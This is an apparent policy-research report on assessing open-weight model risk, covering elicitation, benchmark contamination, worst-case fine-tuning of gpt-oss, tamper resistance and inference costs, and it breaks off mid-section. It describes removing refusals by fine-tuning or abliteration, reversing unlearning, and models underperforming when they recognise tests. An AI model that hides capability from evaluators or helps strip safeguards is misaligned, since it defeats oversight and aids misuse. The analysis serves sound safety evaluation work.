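Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' example, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 came third from the bottom of the 33 models, below the much older Llama 2 7B, because it kept running out of tokens before giving an answer. Another reasoning model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 80.5% on programming and under 3% on everything else, which looks like a similar fault. A set-up that lowers a model's score by only ten points is much harder to notice, and it can put a hazardous model below the threshold.

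Contamination, which happens when test questions or answers get into the training data, usually makes a model look better than it is. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. But on a programming test that CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) had never published, GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. The US government has since helped develop a chemistry test with 600 unpublished questions. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI, which wrote the test, put the best models at about 67%. Human participants can contaminate a study too. Some of Zhang and colleagues' novices found questions from two of the tests online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early for one of those tests.

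A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark once the top three models are within one percentage point of the maximum. GPQA Diamond doesn't yet meet that threshold, since the best score in CAISI's assessment was 95.5%, but it already fails to separate GLM-5.2 from stronger models. Realistic tests can saturate too. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI called the result a lower bound on what the two models can do, though Help Net Security noted that a router fault gave them an easier start than AISI intended.

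A model may also recognise that it is taking a test and respond differently. A simulated network has a fictional company and no real employees, and benchmark questions often share a format. If a model performs worse when it detects such signs, evaluators can't tell whether a low score reflects a lack of ability. They can look for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning, or disguise the same task and see whether the score changes. With open weights, they can also train the model on similar tasks before testing it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss for biology and hacking. Training makes it harder for a model to underperform, but can't rule it out.

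## Comparing a modified model with what is already available

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on harmful tasks before releasing it because an attacker could do the same afterwards. Testing a model as released gives only a lower limit on what people can get out of its weights. The developer of a hosted model can reasonably test the version people will use, with its refusals and filters in place. Tse and colleagues want the developer of an open model to test how capable a well-resourced team could make it by fine-tuning.

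Possible users can be sorted into four groups: ordinary users who run whatever they can download, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams that can fully retrain a model, and actors with money, data and computing power comparable to a model developer's. Published weights are available to all four groups at once, so an evaluator worried about ordinary users still has to test what experts could make for them.

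### The safety gap and model size

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much dangerous ability a model's safeguards hide. They found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had published tests of their models with the safeguards removed, so they ran their own. They tested five Llama 3 models (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and five Qwen 2.5 models (0.5 billion to 72 billion).

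A direct test would need dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing those would itself be a risk. Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied two other measures instead:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The safety gap is how much the product of accuracy and compliance changes when someone removes the safeguards, either by fine-tuning on a small set of examples or by abliteration.

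On biology, the Llama models' accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The original models typically answered fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the modified ones answered up to 95%. If every model answered 5% before modification and 95% after, accuracy multiplied by the share of requests answered would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest model, an increase of about 0.5, and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest, an increase of about 0.8. The Qwen models showed the same pattern.

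With safeguards in place, nearly all the models looked equally harmless, because the larger ones knew more but also refused more reliably. Someone who tested only the released versions would have concluded that size did not affect the danger. Larger models also lost less quality when Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned away their refusals.

Parameter count therefore has some value as an indicator within one family of models, but the effect is modest. The largest Llama has 405 times as many parameters as the smallest, yet it scored only 30 points higher, or about 3.5 points per doubling. Even the smallest scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. The accuracy test mostly measures knowledge, which Li found to follow size unusually closely, so the pattern may be weaker for tasks that depend on reasoning or using tools.

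Dombrowski and colleagues point out that two families are too few to establish a general rule, and that the product may overestimate the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. The models also had only ordinary refusal training, so the results may not apply to models with safeguards designed to survive modification.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Evaluators judge marginal risk by comparing the modified model with the best alternative the same person could use. The choice of alternative can completely change the result.

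| Baseline | What the comparison shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search without AI | How much AI helps with the task at all | It credits the new model with help that existing models already give |
| Existing open models | What the release adds for someone who wants weights they can modify and run unobserved | It exaggerates the addition if the evaluator modifies only the new model |
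| Hosted closed models | Whether the ability is new to the world | It assumes that attackers can get past monitoring, bans and registration |

The fairest comparison for an open release is usually with existing open models, because they offer the same freedoms. A hosted model of equal ability is less useful to an attacker, and the difference has grown as companies restrict their strongest models. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. An open model with half the hacking ability of a restricted one could therefore still be the best that most attackers can get.

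Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with any baseline. One reason, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, is that the shared baselines evaluators need are hard to establish. Two developers who both report a small marginal risk may have compared their models with different baselines.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

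The best-documented comparison of this kind is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open models it released in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether attackers could fine-tune the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyber, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. High is a threshold in OpenAI's safety rules, and in biology it means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

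OpenAI imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Its researchers simulated this attacker using the company's best training methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser, and on hacking tasks with a terminal and a browser.

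They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below its High capability threshold. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent attackers who trick a hosted model into helping or split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

**Biology.** The main comparison used four tests.

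| Test | Task | Modified gpt-oss against open models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that is rarely written down | About equal to Kimi K2 | One point better |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a laboratory procedure | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Worse |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Within the margin of error of all three | Worse |
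| TroubleshootingBench | Explain failures in unpublished procedures that experts had used themselves | Significantly better | Worse |

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. After modification, it beat the experts' score of roughly 20%, so a developer who tested only the released version would have greatly underestimated the model's ability. The modified model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

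SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

OpenAI trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and kept the hardest, professional-level puzzles for the final test. Training raised its score on these only slightly, within the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model failed completely without hints.

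Removing refusals made no difference to hacking because the original model had never refused these tasks. The browser helped little because the model didn't use it on 74% of tasks and found something useful on only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management or abandoning promising approaches too early. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

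OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level when both worked without a browser. OpenAI accepted that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, but decided it would not significantly advance what was possible.

An outside measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), supports that conclusion. Epoch AI calculates it by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score. gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, below two open models that were already available, DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 (142.2) and Alibaba's July 2025 version of Qwen3 (145.8). However, the uncertainty ranges overlap, and the index measures general ability rather than ability in biology.

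OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools, so it probably underestimated them and overstated what gpt-oss added. But the study's training data was limited and its tools were simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than the researchers did. The only test on which gpt-oss was clearly ahead was TroubleshootingBench, which the open models were least likely to have seen in training because its procedures were not online. A reviewer who gave that test the most weight could reasonably have called the addition more than small.

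Worst-case testing is hard to carry out and to check. It takes a team that can train large models, and before release, outsiders can do it only if the developer lets them use the weights. OpenAI described its methods only in general terms, to avoid helping attackers, so nobody else can repeat the test exactly. A developer could also get a reassuring result by making only a half-hearted attempt at the attack.

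The results also go out of date. In August 2025, no model in the study could get through the simulated networks unaided. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed AISI's The Last Ones, and anyone comparing a new release with open models now has to use that result as the baseline.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between open and closed models indicates how soon an ability that only hosted models have will be available without their controls. Epoch AI calculated this lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open model available that day and found the last date on which the strongest model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, up from about three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

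"Not significantly better" is a generous standard, because an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of Epoch's resampled estimates. If the open model's best estimate has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points. For example, of two models released three days apart in April, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4.

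Government institutes have made similar comparisons for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, matched GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models. AISI's earlier internal tests found that open models released from January to September 2025 lagged closed models by 6 to 10 months.

| Source | What it measured | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
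|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best available each day | 4 months (6 on the stricter standard) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
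| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure doesn't necessarily mean that open models have fallen further behind, because Epoch AI and AISI used different tests. AISI also warned that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will match the big jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. CAISI's two figures come from matching GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 in general ability and with Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking.

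There is much less evidence on biology. The safety organisation SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2 and found it a few months behind the leading closed models in both biology and hacking, according to a second-hand account in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

All these figures could be wrong by months. Epoch AI thinks it may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, but noted that private tests may exaggerate it when evaluators run open models through outside companies that serve them badly. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, objects that both Epoch AI and CAISI use simple test set-ups without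 the coding tools that the models trained with, which an attacker would use.

### Small steps and a moving baseline

Developers who compare each release only with the best existing open model can greatly increase the danger through a series of small steps. Suppose a model gives attackers serious help once it scores 45% on some test, the best open model scores 30%, and the rule allows any release that scores up to 4 points above the best one available. Five releases that each add 3 points would all pass, and the last would score 45%. OpenAI warned about this in the gpt-oss study and recommended considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

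The least careful developer sets the baseline for everyone else. If one company published a model scoring 50% without testing it, the rule would let its competitors release models scoring up to 54%.

GLM-5.3 is an example of how a baseline changes. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. An evaluator who uses the best open model as a baseline will now count that ability as already available, so a new model with the same ability will appear to add nothing.

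Comparing a release with the strongest closed models has a similar flaw. Tse and colleagues suggest lighter checks for open models well below the strongest closed ones. A model that doesn't qualify for lighter checks now could then qualify a year later, as it could under a compute threshold that rises with the strongest models. They recognise that small increases can add up across releases, and recommend that developers periodically review whether the threshold for release should change.

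An evaluator can reduce the problem by fixing the baseline at one date and counting the total increase since then. In the example above, a limit of 6 points over the original 30% would stop the third release, at 39%. An absolute threshold on the modified model's score is simpler, because it doesn't depend on what other developers have published.

Developers reply that if attackers can download an equally good model from someone else, withholding one deprives legitimate users of a useful tool without preventing any attacks. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, adds that open models help defenders, and that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web, considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer.

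The argument that withholding a model prevents nothing is sound when the existing model is equivalent. Establishing equivalence means comparing both models after modification and checking that the new one is no cheaper to run or easier to adapt, since a small model with the same score as a very large one makes the ability available to many more people. OpenAI mentions ease of fine-tuning and of running the model among the factors its scores left out.

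The argument that a release adds little risk is weaker when no equivalent model is available yet and the developer only expects a competitor to release one. Withholding the model then delays attackers' access, which helps if defenders use the time. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a window in which defenders can prepare. The delay may be short when other open developers are close behind. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026, and Moonshot had announced that it would release the weights of Kimi K3, which did better on two hacking tests, at the end of July. Withholding GLM-5.2 would have delayed attackers' access to that level of ability by about six weeks.

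Each developer can truthfully say that withholding its own model would achieve little, but if they all release their models for that reason, the level of danger keeps rising. This argument can therefore justify a release only when an equally hazardous model is already available.

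## How much effort it takes to change released weights

Two models can score the same after modification but differ in how hard they were to modify. Far more people can have the dangerous version if one person with a rented machine can make it in an evening than if it takes a funded team six months. Tamper resistance is the effort required to modify a model. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work burdensome. Evaluators therefore have to measure tamper resistance as a matter of degree.

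### Effort curves

A curve of hazard-test score against effort is more informative than the single number that developers of defences often report, such as how many training steps a safeguard survived. For each amount of effort e, let C(e) be the highest score anyone has got from the weights using no more than e. C(0) is the score of the model as released. The curve never falls, because someone able to put in more effort can always stop early.

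Here are two invented models on a test where 45% is the dangerous level.

| Spent on modification | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 20% |
| $100 | 40% | 21% |
| $1,000 | 46% | 25% |
| $10,000 | 47% | 34% |
| $100,000 | 48% | 52% |

An evaluator can compare the two curves at a fixed budget or at a fixed score. As released, B looks riskier. At $1,000, A scores far higher and is already dangerous. B reaches 45% only between $10,000 and $100,000, but then passes A. The early jump in A's curve is typical of a model that refuses questions it could answer, while B answers everything but needs training on most of the material. Because the curves cross, which model is riskier depends on the budget.

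Studies also measure effort in different units, including tokens, training steps and compute, which Casper and colleagues say makes results hard to compare. A training step is one adjustment of the parameters, usually based on several examples at once, so 300 steps with eight examples each use 2,400 examples. Money is the easiest unit to compare across models, and it can make a defence look much weaker. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence that multiplies the steps by ten might then raise an attacker's bill from $5 to $50.

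Every measured curve is provisional, because someone may later find an attack that takes less effort. Such an attack moves the curve up, and no later discovery can move it back down. The effort that evaluators measure is an upper limit on what a clever attacker needs.

### Removing refusals

The broadest measurements come from *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, trying 40 settings for each attack on each model. An automated judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The study counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. This condition matters because a damaged model can look dangerous while being of little use to anyone. Without it, one attack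 on Qwen3 8B cut the model's knowledge score from 59% to 18%.

For all 21 models, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 while preserving general ability. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst-case scores ranged only from 0.86 to 0.90.

The cost is low for much larger models too. According to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, researchers from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and other institutions fine-tuned Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the spring of 2026 with less than $500 of compute. The work took about ten hours and cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5%, while leaving its other abilities largely intact. Dombrowski and colleagues needed only 51 training examples for fine-tuning, and abliteration involves no training.

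An indicator that has nearly the same value for every model can't separate hazardous models from harmless ones. A threshold for "refusals removable at low cost" would probably select all 200 invented models in the earlier example.

The small differences that remain mostly reflect ability rather than resistance to tampering. After tampering, the assistant versions of Llama 3 scored higher than the base versions, which had not been trained as assistants. Hossain and colleagues found that the two refused at similar rates, but the assistant versions gave better answers. A capability assessment measures that ability more directly. Evaluators of an open-weight model can assume that its refusals will be gone and spend their time on the capabilities that remain.

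### Restoring or adding an ability

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, a process called unlearning. The knowledge mostly seems to stay in the weights in a form that the model no longer uses, so an attacker may not have to teach the model the material again. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a November 2025 supplement to the *International AI Safety Report*, cites research that reversed unlearning by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Tse and colleagues cite a case in which ten examples, unrelated to the removed subject, were enough. An unlearned model's effort curve looks much like that of a model that refuses, starting low and rising steeply.

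Adding an ability the model never had is different because the attacker has to supply what is missing. For some abilities, this means examples that few people own, such as detailed records of failed laboratory procedures. It can also mean long training with a reliable way to score the model's attempts. OpenAI's training barely improved gpt-oss at professional-level hacking puzzles. Models whose developers filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data have also withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, far more than models trained to forget such material after pretraining.

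The effort needed to train a released model to do a harmful task is partly a measure of the model's hazard, because models differ in how much of the task they already know. A strong model may need a little extra training on one step, while a weak one may need training on almost the whole task.

There is much less evidence about the cost of adding a dangerous ability than about the cost of removing refusals. Most published tests measure refusals or unlearned knowledge, and hardly anyone has plotted how a dangerous ability grows as spending rises from $100 to $1 million. Casper and colleagues say it's unclear how much the need for suitable training data limits attackers. If it is the main obstacle, a curve based on compute costs would make the task look cheaper than it is.

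### Why tests of defences overstate them

Researchers have been trying to build resistance to tampering into model weights since at least 2023. In one common approach, the developer simulates tampering attacks during training and adjusts the model to make them less effective. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced one such method, TAR, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and described it as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks they tried.

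Hossain and colleagues later attacked the TAR model that its creators had published. Its worst-case harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, a modest improvement. But even before the attack, it scored only about 18% on the general knowledge test, against 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from ignoring the requested answer format and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR to three models themselves, it helped slightly on one and had no effect on the other two.

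According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while outside teams have found that the best methods last only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Several hundred steps can use a few thousand examples, so the difference in units may explain part of the gap, but it can't explain the larger claims.

A more important reason is that many developers test their defences against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues demonstrated this by tuning two defences against an attack limited to 64 training steps on data that was only 2% harmful, then attacking the same models at full strength.

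| Model | Defence | Weakened attack, no defence | Weakened attack, with defence | Full-strength attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 | At least 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, base version | Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 | At least 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, assistant version | A variant of TAR | 0.39 | 0.22 | At least 0.82 |

The first row's weakened results alone would misleadingly suggest that Booster had nearly solved the problem for Qwen3. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which small changes in training settings removed supposedly tamper-resistant safeguards. A developer who tries only one or two settings will easily miss the ones that remove the safeguards.

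A defence can also appear to succeed because it has damaged the model's general abilities. Two of the seven methods that Hossain and colleagues tested cut Llama's knowledge scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, and the models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness after the attacks. Anyone judging a claim of tamper resistance should therefore ask for results from an outside team that searched widely for good attacks, and for the model's general scores before and after the defence. Tse and colleagues want developers to report wider uncertainty for the remaining risk of an open model than for a hosted one, because so much depends on whether the open model's safety training survives.

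Weak defences still have some value because ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. After such training, one defended version of Llama 3 had an average harmfulness score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. This reduction matters to a company adapting a model for its customers, but much less to someone deciding whether the weights could help an attacker.

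### Who makes the effort

A budget on an effort curve is hard to interpret unless the evaluator specifies who might have that budget. Tse and colleagues' framework divides possible users into four tiers according to what they can do with the weights.

| Tier | What they can do, according to Tse and colleagues | What the results above suggest they can get |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run models with existing software, published jailbreaks and ready-made bypass tools, without changing the weights | Whatever others have modified and published |
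| Skilled developers | Fine-tune and edit models with public tools on one machine | Models without refusals, and probably abilities hidden by unlearning |
| Professional teams | Fully fine-tune a model, build agents around it and optimise the whole system | The same from the largest models, and perhaps some new abilities |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on expertise, private data, money and compute comparable to a developer's | New abilities, where money and data can supply them |

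The tiers combine several qualities that don't always go together. For example, a wealthy group may have no engineers, or a skilled engineer may know nothing about biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* separates six qualities: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. It recommends that evaluators write down their assumptions about the attacker before testing, as medical researchers do with their plans for analysing a trial. Otherwise, an evaluator can dismiss a bad result afterwards by saying that no realistic attacker would have tried so hard.

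The tiers also interact because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one skilled team can supply every ordinary user by publishing its modified version. In *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary on terrorist misuse, Hadley (2026) also stresses that anyone with enough computing power can adapt and redistribute an open-weight model. There is already evidence of this effect. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and they cite text models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks.

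Average effort is a bad indicator because people can republish modified weights. Suppose 10,000 people want a version of a model without refusals. Ten of them could make one for $500, and the others would each have to spend $20,000, mostly on hiring help. The average cost is almost $20,000, but if one of the ten publishes a modified version, the other 9,999 people only need to download it. The relevant figure is the lowest cost among people willing to share their work.

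A modified version of a model can be likely to become public even if each person able to make one is unlikely to share it. If 200 people can modify the model and each has an independent 2% chance of publishing the result, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%.

The argument is weaker for expensive modifications. Fewer people can make them, and someone who has paid $100,000 to teach a model a dangerous skill may want to keep it secret. An evaluator could check the curve for a dangerous ability at two budgets: the most that someone likely to publish would spend, and the most that a well-resourced actor would spend for private use. A high score at the first budget would mean that many more people could get the ability. A skilled developer's budget is enough to remove refusals, so ordinary users will soon have what the developer can make.

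### Whether size makes modification harder

Tse and colleagues think mainly well-resourced actors will misuse the largest open models, partly because those models are hard to fine-tune. If they are right, a high parameter count would offer some protection.

Safeguards don't seem to be any stronger in larger models. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned larger models on 64 harmful examples. Llama 3 70B reached a harmfulness score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3 32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the smaller version. With another attack, the two Qwen models scored almost the same. These tests covered only two large models and fewer settings than the rest of the study.

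Hardware is a limited obstacle to changing released weights. Dombrowski and colleagues' software can modify models of up to about 300 billion parameters on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. At two bytes per parameter, a model of that size takes up 600 gigabytes, and the eight chips together have 640 gigabytes of memory. To fine-tune the 405-billion-parameter Llama model on the same hardware, Dombrowski and colleagues had to store its parameters at lower precision and write separate code.

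Kimi K3, at 5.6 terabytes, would fill 70 of these chips. Few people own that many, but they can rent them. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for training V3, nine eight-chip machines cost $144 an hour. Training a model takes more memory than storing it, but even with four times as many chips, ten hours would cost less than $6,000. Kimi K2.5, from the same series as the trillion-parameter K2.6, cost little to modify, which suggests that this estimate is reasonable.

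For the largest models, the scarcer resource is probably people who can keep dozens of machines working together. Changing the weights then takes a professional team rather than a skilled developer, so fewer people could do it. This barrier doesn't help much if one of those teams publishes its version, because users who download a modified copy of K3 don't have to pay for the modification, though they still need enough hardware to run it.

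## Running costs and hardware needs

Modifying a model is a one-time step, but running it takes computing power every time. The cost of running a model therefore affects how many people can use its dangerous abilities, and how often.

### Expected cost per completed task

If an attempt at a task costs c and succeeds with probability p, a user needs 1/p attempts on average. The inference cost per task is then

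expected cost per completed task = c / p

If an attempt uses 100 million tokens at $1 per million, it costs $100. If 30% of attempts succeed, a completed task costs about $333 on average. As a real-world example of cost per completed task, Epoch AI reported roughly $1,000 for each working Firefox attack by GLM-5.3.

Hosting companies usually advertise a price per token, which doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses on a task or how often it succeeds.

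| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $1 | $3 |
| Tokens per attempt | 100 million | 40 million |
| Cost per attempt | $100 | $120 |
| Success rate | 30% | 60% |
| Expected cost per completed task | $333 | $200 |

A model whose tokens cost three times as much as another's can still complete a task for less if it uses less than a third as many tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) warns that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can be cheaper per token than older models and still cost more per task. It therefore multiplies token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark.

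The formula assumes that attempts are independent. A model that always solves three tasks out of ten and never solves the other seven also scores 30%, but paying for more attempts will not get the other seven solved. Evaluators can distinguish the two cases by repeating each task.

Cost estimates are also very uncertain when they are based on few attempts. For example, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts at The Last Ones, so a completed attack could cost anywhere from about twice to more than a hundred times as much as one attempt.

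Users also have to find out which attempts worked. If checking costs v, the formula becomes (c + v) / p. A hacker can check an exploit almost for free by running it. If checking a laboratory procedure took $2,000 of materials and time, the $333 task would cost $7,000, and a cheaper model would hardly change the total. Running costs are therefore a better indicator of risk for hacking and mass fraud than for biological weapons.

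### How much memory a model needs

A model runs well only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that run it. The calculation is simple:

memory = total parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often release weights at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, and users can quantize them to 4 bits (half a byte). The table uses Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory (Osman 2026, *The Desktop Frontier*), and the H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes.

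| Model size | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Chips needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | One RTX 5090 |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | One H100 |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-V3) | 1.3 TB | 336 GB | Five H100s |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | Eighteen H100s |

These figures cover only the weights. A real system needs somewhat more memory to hold the text the model is working on. Quantization can make a model slightly worse, so an evaluator who wants to know what home users will get should test the 4-bit version.

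Parameter count is a very good guide to who can run a model on their own computer, though it is a poor measure of what the model can do.

Compute is a much smaller obstacle than memory. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives a figure of roughly two operations per parameter, so DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. A misuse attempt of 100 million tokens takes 7.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, about a 450,000th of what DeepSeek used to pretrain the model.

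### Renting instead of buying

Users can rent these chips, as someone modifying a large model would. At $2 per chip-hour, three eight-chip machines, enough to hold K3 at 4 bits, would cost $48 an hour, or $480 for a ten-hour attack.

Most users don't have to rent machines, because other companies run open models and charge by the token. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected prices for 3,208 open and closed models from 86 providers. Providers spread the cost of their machines over many customers, so a user can send K3 a single question without paying to rent 24 chips for an hour.

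Renting puts another company between the user and the model. A host that runs the model and sells its output can monitor and block users, much as a closed developer can. A company that rents out bare machines sees much less, and a customer who wants a model without refusals can load a modified copy onto those machines. Users can run a model that fits on a gaming graphics card without any outside company. Use of large models is therefore easier to monitor than use of small ones, but only if the host or rental company chooses to monitor it or is legally required to.

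### Why a high running cost can point either way

High running costs limit how many people can use a model, but they can also be a sign that it is more capable. Kimi K3 is among the hardest open models to run and also among the strongest. It displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a front-end coding leaderboard within a day of its launch on 16 July 2026, according to The Wire China. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth.

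Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the strongest models on the study's benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold per year between April 2024 and November 2025, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, was associated with higher spending on inference, but the share was much smaller for mathematics and programming.

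Longer tasks explain part of the increase. Epoch AI notes that harder tasks often need more steps, however good the model is. A blog post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that running leading models on the hardest tasks they can complete half the time costs about 3% of what a person would charge. It adds that this share hasn't risen as models have improved. If the same were true of harmful tasks, anyone who could afford to hire a criminal hacker could easily afford to run the model, and the main limit would be the model's ability.

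A regulator can't sensibly set a threshold on memory or price per token. Blocking models that need more than 60 gigabytes of memory would allow the ones most people can run, and blocking models below that limit would stop many harmless ones while still allowing K3.

Cost per completed hazardous task avoids this problem, because a model that usually fails has a high cost per success. For example, three models might attempt the same cyber attack. A small one costs $5 per attempt and succeeds once in a thousand, for $5,000 per success. A very large one costs $300 per attempt and succeeds 30% of the time, for $1,000 per success. A medium-sized model distilled from the large one costs $20 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, for $100 per success. The medium-sized model makes the attack cheapest, although ranking by size or price per token would put it in the middle.

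How much the cost of an attack matters depends on the harm. A fraudster who needs thousands of successes may give up if each costs $100 and brings in $50. Someone who wants to cause one catastrophe needs only one success and may be willing to pay $100,000 for it. Evaluators should compare the cost with what the attacker could gain or is willing to spend. A low cost is a clear warning, but a high cost gives little reassurance about rare, extremely damaging attacks.

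### Misuse campaigns on ordinary hardware

Puri estimated the hardware needed for four kinds of misuse with models of 30 billion parameters or fewer, based on past cases:

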